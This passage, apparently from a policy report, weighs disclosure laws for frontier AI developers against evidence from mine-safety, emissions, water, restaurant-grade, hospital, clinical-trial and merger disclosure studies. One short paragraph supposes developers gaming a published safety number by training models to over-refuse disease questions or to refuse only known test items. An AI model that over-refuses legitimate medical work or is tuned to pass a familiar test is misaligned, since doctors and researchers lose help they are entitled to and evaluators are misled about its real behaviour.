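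Confidential filing is thus the main reply to the racing objection, and legislators have partly adopted it. In California, developers send their summaries of risks from internal use only to the state. Kolt and colleagues would give information about current and upcoming training runs only to governments, but would share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and for the company's governance.

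But keeping a report secret removes most of the ways it could change a release decision. Customers, investors and journalists can't respond to a report they never see, so any change depends almost entirely on an official who understands it and has the power to act. A secret report also doesn't show competitors that a company has slowed down, which is the information that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. An authority could perhaps publish only that information, for example by confirming that no company has begun a training run above an agreed size.

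### Vague promises

A duty to publish safety rules and follow them gives a company a reason to write rules that forbid very little. The developer in the release example would lose $350 million by following a rule that forbade the release. A promise to deploy only when "appropriate safeguards" are in place would cost it nothing, because the developer decides what is appropriate. It also writes the framework before it knows what its next models will be able to do, so a vague rule protects it from blocking a release it later wants to make. Stricter enforcement can make this worse by giving companies more reason to promise less. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) raises a similar concern about financial reporting, where enforcing the mandatory rules could have unintended effects on what companies disclose voluntarily.

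A company that fears lawsuits may instead list every conceivable danger, which protects it in court but doesn't help readers judge which dangers are likely. American public companies, for example, must list the risks to their business in their annual reports. *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission has questioned whether this requirement still serves its purpose, because a discussion meant to fill two or three pages has become one of the longest parts of a typical report.

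Vagueness in a developer's commitments most weakens the mechanisms that depend on detecting breaches. Staff can't report a breach of a commitment that has no definite content, and an attorney general can't prove one. Determining whether developers have weakened their commitments requires systematic checks of what they publish.

Lawmakers can respond by writing the questions themselves. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting requirements for frontier AI should be quite specific, even where other duties stay general, because regulators have long experience collecting information. Lawmakers could ask which tests were run, on which version of the model and by whom, what the scores were, and what score would have stopped the release. The last question is the most valuable because answering it commits the company in advance. New York's demand for detail is a small step in this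 direction, and its new office could go further.

American constitutional law limits what a state can make developers disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that compelled disclosure can raise free-speech objections, and that a requirement is more likely to survive in court if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is highly subjective. A state would therefore find it easier to defend a rule requiring a developer to publish test scores and dates than one requiring it to publish an opinion on how dangerous its model is.

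## Studies of public disclosure in other industries

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how strongly customers, investors and officials react to what developers publish. Other industries have published safety and pollution records for decades, and economists have studied the results. In several of the more careful studies, companies that had to publish improved by roughly a tenth. But one of the most famous findings of success did not hold up when other researchers collected more data. Some companies moved the problem to places the rule didn't cover, and at least one scheme seems to have harmed the people it was meant to help.

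### How a natural experiment works

Comparing an industry before and after a disclosure rule is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because technology, prices and other laws change at the same time. A natural experiment compares firms that happened to fall under the rule with similar firms that did not. Suppose injuries fall from 10 a year to 7 at mines under a new rule, and from 10 to 8 at mines outside it. Researchers use the second group to estimate what would have happened without the rule, so they credit the rule with preventing one injury a year, not three. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years. A 95 per cent range around the estimate allows for chance, but not for the possibility that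 this assumption is wrong.

The effect of the Toxics Release Inventory, the best-known American disclosure programme, is hard to isolate. Congress created this public register after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and required factories to report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to it. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, and supporters of disclosure have cited the fall ever since. But the figures began with the rule, so they cannot be compared with an earlier trend. Most large manufacturers had to report, which left no obvious comparison group, and other pollution laws became stricter in the same years.

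James Hamilton found in 1995 that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first pollution figures came out. That makes pressure from shareholders plausible, but it doesn't show that factories polluted less as a result. Factories also estimated their own releases, so they could report a fall by changing how they estimated. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show falls as large as the factories had reported.

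### Mine safety in financial reports

American financial law provided a better test. In April 2010, an accident at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger and orders miners out of the area.

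The Mine Safety and Health Administration had already been posting all this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and outsiders had trouble working out which listed company owned which mine. The law therefore mainly changed how many people were likely to see the records.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners did not, using data from 2002 to 2013. Relative to the other mines, the reporting mines received 11 per cent fewer citations for safety violations per hour of inspection. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about 5 to 16 per cent. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept one off work for at least a week, fell by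 13 per cent, but that estimate is much less precise, with a range of about 2 to 21 per cent.

Fewer citations could mean that mines became safer, or that inspectors became reluctant to write citations that would appear in a company's annual report. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at minor citations, which companies don't have to report. If inspectors had been relabelling severe violations as minor ones, minor citations should have risen, but they fell by about 6 per cent. Severe citations fell more, by about 21 per cent, so inspectors may have become somewhat more lenient, but leniency can't easily explain the fall in injuries.

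The disaster itself might also have alarmed listed companies more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at 2006, when another fatal accident led to a safety law that covered every mine, and found that the two groups had reacted similarly. The improvement in safety came with a fall of about 7 per cent in output per hour at the reporting coal mines, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9 per cent of revenue.

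Investors probably supplied some of the pressure. In the two days after a company filed an imminent-danger notice, its share price fell by an average of 0.41 per cent relative to the market, although this estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero. After a coal-mine owner's first notice, the fall was about 2 per cent, but that estimate is based on just 18 notices. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the government's website. Senior managers also had to sign off on the safety record every quarter along with the accounts, which may have had a separate effect.

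### Greenhouse gases and the exempt power plants

Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required most facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions. It publishes the reported emissions on a searchable online map but sets no limit on them under the programme. For power plants, as for mines, most of the information already existed in less convenient government records. Those records also covered smaller plants, so researchers had a comparison group.

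Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied 2,055 coal, oil and gas plants between 2004 and 2018. Emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7.1 per cent at the reporting plants relative to the others, with a range of about 4 to 10 per cent. The fall was 10 per cent for plants that belonged to listed companies. Reporting plants that burned coal or oil were also more likely to change their main fuel, but some might have switched anyway because natural gas became cheap in the same years.

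Companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants lowered emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them at the exempt ones, by between 25 and 56 per cent. This also casts doubt on the 7 per cent figure, because the exempt plants are part of the comparison group. When a company moves its dirtier generation from a reporting plant to an exempt one, the measured gap between the two grows even if the company emits as much as before. In a later journal version, Yang and colleagues find that the reduction does not hold at the level of the whole company. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, who also studied whole companies under the same programme, found that affected firms lowered their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) but not their total emissions.

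Two related studies that Yang and colleagues discuss found reductions of a similar size. Tomar compared American industrial facilities outside the power sector with Canadian facilities, and estimated that the American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 per cent after the figures became public. Managers seem to have used the data to compare their plants with competitors', partly because they expected legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect. The study has only one year of data from before publication, so it provides little evidence on earlier trends.

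Downar and colleagues studied a 2013 British rule that required listed companies to report their total emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to other European firms, without a significant change in their gross margins. A public register already listed emissions from many individual sites, but complex ownership had made it hard to add them up by company.

In a 2026 conference paper covering several countries, Tan, Luo and Su report that disclosure mandates reduced both companies' own emissions and those in their supply chains, which suggests that the companies hadn't simply moved the pollution to suppliers. The G&A Institute reports that the EPA has sought to end federal reporting, so the American programme may not last long enough for much further study.

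Not every disclosure scheme has worked. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found state reporting rules had no effect on power plants' emissions. Another study they cite found that under earlier disclosure laws in the electricity sector, clean companies became cleaner while dirty ones changed little. That pattern would be discouraging for frontier AI, because much of the danger may come from the least careful developer.

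### Drinking water and customers who can't leave

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require American water utilities to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Few households can choose their water supplier, so a utility with a bad record loses hardly any customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Their severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which adds that a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, was less optimistic.

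These are the largest effects in any of the stronger studies, but they come from one state. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) repeated the analysis with national data for 1990 to 2001 and again found that the reporting requirement reduced health violations. The results were less robust for additional methods of disclosure than for the basic requirement, so mailing the report may matter less than it appeared to in Massachusetts. The count of violations also depends on what a utility samples and reports, so a manager who fears bad publicity can reduce it either by cleaning the water or by taking samples at a more favourable time.

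If the effect is real, it probably came from complaints, local politics and managers' embarrassment, since customers couldn't switch to another water company. This is relevant to catastrophic risks from AI because most of the possible victims aren't the developer's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere either. But a water company serves a particular town, whose residents know whom to blame and can complain to local officials. The people exposed to a dangerous AI model may live anywhere, and most have no comparable way to put pressure on its developer.

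### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For about fifteen years, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of disclosure that worked. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window based on their hygiene inspections, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

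Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Restaurants with an A took in about 5 per cent more than those with a B after the cards were introduced, whereas takings had not depended on scores before. Effects were similar in cities where restaurants could choose whether to display the card, as the theory of unravelling predicts, though owners there may just have expected display to become mandatory soon.

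Hygiene scores can rise because kitchens become cleaner or because inspectors become more generous, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records to see which had happened. Admissions for food-related illness had fallen by 20 per cent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, while admissions for other digestive disorders had not. This convinced many readers that the grades had made restaurants safer. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61 per cent of the debates it identified.

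Ho and colleagues had accepted the result themselves. They were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, and planned to count hospital admissions. But admissions varied so much by chance that the trial could not have reliably detected even a 20 per cent fall. To understand why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009; the original study had covered only 1995 to 1999. They also added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more common than hospital admissions, and salmonella reports going back to 1964.

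The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had occurred in Southern California shortly before restaurant grading began. The main cause appears to have been contamination at one large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in the two counties.

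| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year Los Angeles introduced grades, its rate fell by 20 per cent and Orange County's by 41 per cent. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, so they mistook the end of a regional epidemic for the effect of the cards.

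Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They reran the original analysis as though the rest of Southern California had adopted grading in 1998, and found an apparent fall of about a quarter in food-related admissions there, the same as in Los Angeles. They also found that the original model wrongly fitted one common trend to food poisoning and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles, where the first was falling and the second rising. Once they let the trends differ and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the estimated effect of mandatory grades was zero. The 95 per cent range runs from roughly an 18 per cent fall to a 22 per cent rise, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible, but the data are no longer evidence for one.

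In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. A spillover also seems unlikely to explain why illness fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles.

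Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. But the hospital data were the main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without them, more generous grading by inspectors could explain much of the improvement, and the Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego. Customers seem to respond to hygiene information when they see it at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, in which posting scores online reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 per cent and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

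### Hospitals that avoided the sickest patients

In the 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how each hospital's patients fared after heart bypass surgery. A hospital can improve its report card by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied national data on elderly heart patients insured by Medicare. It found that hospitals in the two states had become more selective, giving severely ill patients fewer bypass operations and more treatments that were less effective but did not count towards the report card.

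The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals. But overall, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients, and concluded that the cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

AI developers face a similar temptation whenever readers judge them by one published number. If that number is the share of dangerous questions a model answers, a developer can lower it by training the model to refuse nearly everything about infectious disease, which would make some useful work harder for doctors and vaccine researchers. A developer could also train its model to refuse the questions in a well-known test but leave it as willing as before to answer slightly different ones. Outside testers can limit this by using questions the developer hasn't seen.

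### The general case for and against mandated disclosure

Disclosure appeals to lawmakers because it costs little and lets them act without agreeing on a standard. Congress required power plant owners to report their carbon dioxide emissions without having to decide how much a plant may emit. Citizens and investors can then apply pressure as they see fit, and companies can choose the cheapest way to improve. Disclosure is also useful when a legislature wants to set a limit later but doesn't yet know enough, which is roughly where governments are with frontier AI. The EPA collected greenhouse-gas data largely to inform future climate policy.

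The leading critics are Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, whose 2011 article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* called the method a "spectacular failure". They argue that people ignore most of the notices they receive, can't understand many of the rest, and face too many decisions to study each one. Lawmakers keep adding notices anyway, because a new notice costs the government little and offends few people. Ho and colleagues point out that even these critics once cited the Los Angeles grades as an example of effective simplification.

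Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful, arguing in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that publication works when it fits into decisions people already make. People must receive simple, relevant information when they are choosing and act on it, and companies must notice the change and respond. Restaurant grades were their model case. Without the hospital result, they lose their best evidence that the whole process improves health, though the Yelp experiment still supports the part about customers.

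Mining and carbon reporting fit this account fairly well if the readers are fund managers and competitors instead of the general public. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies most strongly to long notices for ordinary consumers, and few consumers will read an AI system card. Researchers, journalists and large customers do read them, but these readers may have little power over the company, which is the harder problem.

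Ho and colleagues describe the results of disclosure research as mixed. They cite a study of nursing-home report cards in which patients chose better homes, but only to a "minimal" extent. They also note that nearly fifteen years passed before anyone re-examined the hospital result in Los Angeles, so other well-known findings may be equally fragile.

### From gradual improvements to a single release

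A mine manager can improve safety a little at a time, by repairing one machine or slowing one shift. The 13 per cent fall in injuries is an average over many such changes at thousands of mines. Releasing a frontier model is a single decision, so disclosure prevents a dangerous release only if the cost it adds outweighs the developer's gain. In the example of a $400 million release, that took reactions worth $350 million.

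A fall in share price could in principle cost a developer that much. The average fall after an imminent-danger notice at a mine was 0.41 per cent, which would take $410 million from a company worth $100 billion. But an imminent-danger order shuts part of a mine, which directly costs the owner money, while a report of a dangerous capability may not affect a developer's sales.

The evidence applies better to things a developer can adjust by degrees, such as how many tests it runs, how quickly it repairs a weak safeguard and how widely it opens early access. Public comparison might well improve these modestly. The mining and carbon studies also suggest that presentation matters as much as new information. Several developers already publish test results, but in different formats and with different methods. Requiring them to report the same results in the same form, where large customers and investors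 would see them, might achieve more than requiring them to cover more topics.

But mining companies had to publish what government inspectors found. AI developers' figures come mostly from their own tests, which makes them more like those in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Gaps in coverage, like the exemption for some power plants, could also weaken AI disclosure rules. A developer that wants to avoid publishing bad results can keep a risky model for internal use, which requires no transparency report, or train one with computing power just below the legal threshold. Either choice could make the published record look better without reducing the danger.

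The same methods will not easily show whether AI disclosure laws prevent disasters. Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, too few to measure the effect of restaurant grades with any precision. Catastrophes caused by AI are so far too rare to count. Most of the largest developers also fall under the same laws, which leaves almost no companies to compare them with. Researchers may still be able to measure whether companies test more, delay releases or restrict access. Rules that make a company file its plan before it acts offer a closer comparison for single decisions with large consequences.

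## Studies of duties to file plans before acting

Several American laws require a company or agency to describe a project before it begins. Some let an authority stop the project, while others only let officials and the public read the plan. The clearest evidence of these laws' effects comes from mergers. When Congress exempted smaller deals from advance notice in 2001, investigations of those deals almost ceased and competitors bought each other more often, although Congress had not changed which mergers were illegal. Requiring plans may also improve behaviour when nobody can refuse them, but researchers have found this harder to establish.

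### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The rule also covers private companies' projects that need federal permission.

In the 1980s the US Forest Service considered a permit for a large ski resort in Washington State. Its environmental impact statement acknowledged that the development would harm a herd of mule deer, and suggested ways to limit the harm without committing anyone to them. Opponents sued, and an appeals court ruled that the statement needed a complete plan for limiting the damage and an analysis of the worst case. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), holding that the National Environmental Policy Act forbids "uninformed" but not "unwise" agency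 action. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, as long as it had followed the act's procedure.

A frontier AI law built on this principle would require only disclosure. In a companion case decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court also required an agency to supplement its statement if significant new information appears while part of the project still lies ahead. That requirement would suit AI well, because a developer that files a plan before training learns most of what matters about the model afterwards, and a single early filing would soon be out of date.

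A court can still halt a project until the agency corrects an inadequate impact statement, and a long delay can be expensive enough to kill the project. But *Robertson* limited what opponents could demand, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies about what a statement should cover. The ski resort was never built. According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, it stalled for financial and logistical reasons, and its backers gave up in 1995. Years of litigation may have contributed, but a single case can't show how often impact statements change decisions. Nearly every large federal project with serious environmental effects needs a statement, so there are few similar projects without one to compare.

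### Pollution-prevention plans

During the 1990s, 14 states passed laws that made factories plan how to use and release fewer toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its own production and develop internal rules and goals. The laws set no strict standard for reducing pollution, according to the EPA. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, compare such duties to environmental impact statements. The duties also resemble California's requirement that AI developers have safety frameworks, since in both cases the company decides what its plan contains.

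Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more pounds than the others did. They were also more likely to prevent waste at its source, for example by changing a production process, instead of treating it afterward.

This is a natural experiment, so it provides some evidence that planning itself reduced pollution. The main doubt is that states chose whether to pass the laws. If the states that passed them were also becoming stricter in other ways, those other changes may have caused some of the improvement.

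Bennear also had to rely on factories' own estimates in the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar programmes, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Suppose a factory releases 100 tons of a chemical but reports 60. If an inspector who can check the figure persuades it to cut releases to 80 tons and report them honestly, reported releases rise by 20 tons even though actual releases fall by 20.

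A planning duty probably works best where managers have overlooked a cheap improvement. A factory that studies its waste may find that it has been throwing away chemicals it paid for. An AI developer writing a framework might similarly find that it could run an extra test or fix a weak safeguard at little cost. Holding back a model worth $400 million would be expensive, and Bennear's result gives little reason to think that planning alone would lead a developer to do it.

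### Declaring a trial's outcome in advance

Clinical trials are one test of what happens when people must commit to a plan before they see their results. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, on average one will look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can present that one as a success. Registration requires them to name their main outcome in advance on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Readers can later check whether the published article reports that outcome, though the registry doesn't approve or reject the trial.

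Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research body. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered before publication, and 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only two (8 per cent) showed such a benefit.

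Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the data, almost half might have counted as successes, not far below the earlier 57 per cent.

Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60 per cent before and 64 per cent after), so more frequent comparison with effective treatments, which would make a benefit harder to show, does not explain the later results. Journals' reluctance to publish disappointing results cannot explain why more of them appeared. Improvements in ordinary care for heart patients, which left a new treatment less to add, could still be part of the explanation, as could NHLBI's much greater involvement in designing trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120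 very large trials in many fields, found that only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so disappointing results are common in large trials generally.

According to Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so they can't have registered before starting. They did register before publishing, which may have stopped researchers from changing their main outcome late in the trial, but registration didn't shape the original plan. Because every earlier trial was unregistered and every later one registered, nobody can separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say their design doesn't support a causal conclusion.

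The comparison may still apply to AI, because a developer that runs many tests on a new model and decides afterwards which ones count can usually find grounds for calling the model safe. A framework that names in advance the tests and the score that would stop a release removes some of that freedom. The heart trials suggest that such commitments could lead developers to report results more honestly. The trials don't show that fewer harmful products reach the public, because regulators, not the registry, decide which drugs companies may sell.

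### Trial results and fines that nobody imposed

Since 2007, American law has also required the sponsors of many trials (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them) to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covered and confirmed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay. Posting results a year late could therefore cost a sponsor over $3.6 million, more than California's maximum penalty for one violation of its AI law.

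DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial they could identify whose results were due under the new rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 per cent) had reported on time. Another 23 per cent had reported late, and 36 per cent had not reported. The share reporting on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

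The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4 per cent on time. DeVito and colleagues found no record of any enforcement action under the rule. They estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. When they asked the agency about this, an official replied that its goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance".

Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. This suggests that some sponsors fail because they lack a reliable process, not because they want to hide something. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post on a law firm's blog, Wicks and Clissold (2026) say that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or unclear responsibility. In some cases, the sponsor no longer exists. If AI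 developers behave similarly, the largest ones will mostly file on time, and the gaps will be among new or failing companies.

Reporting has improved since then, but slowly. In October 2023, 77.7 per cent of 19,429 tracked trials complied, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter about medicines. That figure probably includes late reports, so it should be compared with the 64 per cent that had reported at all in 2019. The newsletter added that the FDA had still never fined anyone. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 per cent of studies very likely to be covered still had no results on the site, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

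Sponsors seem much more likely to report results when the FDA contacts them directly than when they are only subject to the general duty. The FDA must send a warning, called a pre-notice, before it can fine a sponsor. By August 2021 it had sent 57, and more than 90 per cent of the recipients had since supplied the missing results. Among those who responded after receiving the warning, half did so within about three weeks. The FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might respond less readily. Wicks and Clissold report that by April 2026 the FDA had sent only 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices of noncompliance in 13 years, so most sponsors that broke the rule could reasonably expect not to hear from it.

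A report filed on time may still be wrong. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, studied late-stage trials published in leading journals. They found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article in 74 per cent of them. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but readers could find them only because there were two accounts of the same trial, whereas for most AI safety tests outsiders have only the developer's account.

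These studies show that more than half of all filings can be late or missing even when the duty is clear and the law allows a large penalty. None of them compares sponsors who actually faced fines with sponsors who didn't, so they can't show how much fines would have improved compliance.

### Merger filings and the threshold change of 2001

Before 1976, American companies could merge first and tell the authorities later. Some competitors hurried to combine their operations in secret "midnight mergers" because a court would then find it hard to separate them. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes one case, over the El Paso Natural Gas Company's purchase of its only potential rival in a market, that lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times. Releasing a model's weights is even harder to undo than a merger.

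The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) before a large merger and then wait 10 to 30 days. If the agencies object, they can negotiate changes or ask a court to block the deal. Most mergers pass without difficulty. In 2020, companies reported 1,637 mergers and the agencies investigated 169, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024).

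In February 2001, Congress raised the size at which companies had to notify the authorities of a merger from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. Smaller mergers that harmed competition remained illegal, and the authorities could still challenge them, but companies no longer had to report them in advance. Filings fell by about 52 per cent in the fiscal year that included the change, even though the old threshold applied for the first four months (FTC and DOJ, 2002). The fall eventually reached about 70 per cent.

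Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment. The yearly averages below come from its online appendix (2018).

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of deals that became exempt | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of deals that became exempt | 160 | 12 |
| Notifications of deals that remained covered | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of deals that remained covered | 286 | 250 |
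| Blocked mergers of any size | 13 | 9 |

The authorities thus almost stopped investigating deals that companies no longer had to report, while investigations of larger deals fell only slightly. To see whether companies also changed their behaviour, Wollmann combined three comparisons: mergers before and after 2001, newly exempt deals and larger ones, and mergers within the same industry and other mergers. The last comparison is important because authorities mostly worry about competitors combining. If small deals had simply become cheaper to complete after 2001, mergers of all kinds should have become more common.

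Mergers became relatively more common only among newly exempt deals between companies in the same industry. Wollmann estimates the increase at 324 mergers a year. When he left out deals above $150 million, to make the two groups more alike, the increase was about 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 12 to 31 per cent. Leaving out software companies also made little difference.

Wollmann interprets this as lost deterrence. In his view, companies had avoided deals that they expected officials to examine and perhaps block, and after 2001 they went ahead with such deals. If he is right, the filing rule worked mainly by discouraging companies from proposing deals, so the number of blocked mergers greatly understates its effect.

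Companies also became less open with the public. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) reports that the number of mergers with an undisclosed price rose by nearly 50 per cent after 2001 relative to those with a published price. When companies had to notify the authorities anyway, they lost nothing by publishing the terms. Once they were exempt, an announcement could alert officials to a deal they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, if a disclosure rule did not cover internal models, AI developers could publish less about them to avoid prompting an inquiry.

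A filing threshold can also affect how companies structure deals. Wollmann notes that the act forbids companies to adjust a merger's value to avoid filing. But *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of research by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, reports that companies successfully manipulate deals to stay below the threshold. AI developers could likewise find ways to stay below the computing-power threshold.

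### Whether the unreported mergers did harm

Stapp accepts that Wollmann's method is sound and that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but he doubts that the study shows any harm. Companies in the same official industry category often don't compete. In 52 of 80 American cartel prosecutions from the 1970s, the category was at least a hundred times as large as the market the cartel affected. Some of the additional mergers may have been harmless deals that companies had previously avoided because they feared a mistaken challenge. Blocked mergers were also too rare before and after 2001 to show whether the authorities stopped fewer bad deals.

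Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism for one industry, kidney dialysis clinics in the United States between 1996 and 2017. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics near home, and two clinics worth a few million dollars each can make up a whole local market. About 4,000 clinics changed owners in this period, and companies had to report only about half of these changes. The government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality.

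The FTC forced the buyer to give up the clinic in nearly 90 per cent of reported purchases that would have left a local market with very little competition. It almost never did so for equally damaging purchases that were exempt from reporting. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and the share admitted to hospital rose by 4 points from 64 per cent. Neither measure had been getting worse before the purchases.

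Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. These figures depend on a model of how patients, companies and the FTC would have behaved, and they leave out companies' filing costs, so they are less certain than the changes in health. A benefit one-tenth as large would still be about 21 times the government's cost.

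### Notices for new chemicals

Chemical manufacturers have faced a similar rule since the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Until 2016, the EPA could impose conditions or prohibit the chemical during that time, but if it did nothing, the company could go ahead. Congress then required the EPA to decide on every notice, which made the system more like a licence.

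In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979. For more than 3,500 of them, about 11 per cent, the review led to some action to reduce the risk. Companies withdrew some notices, often after learning that the EPA was planning restrictions. In other cases, they agreed to conditions on making or using the chemical, or the EPA issued a rule requiring another notice before anyone put it to a new use.

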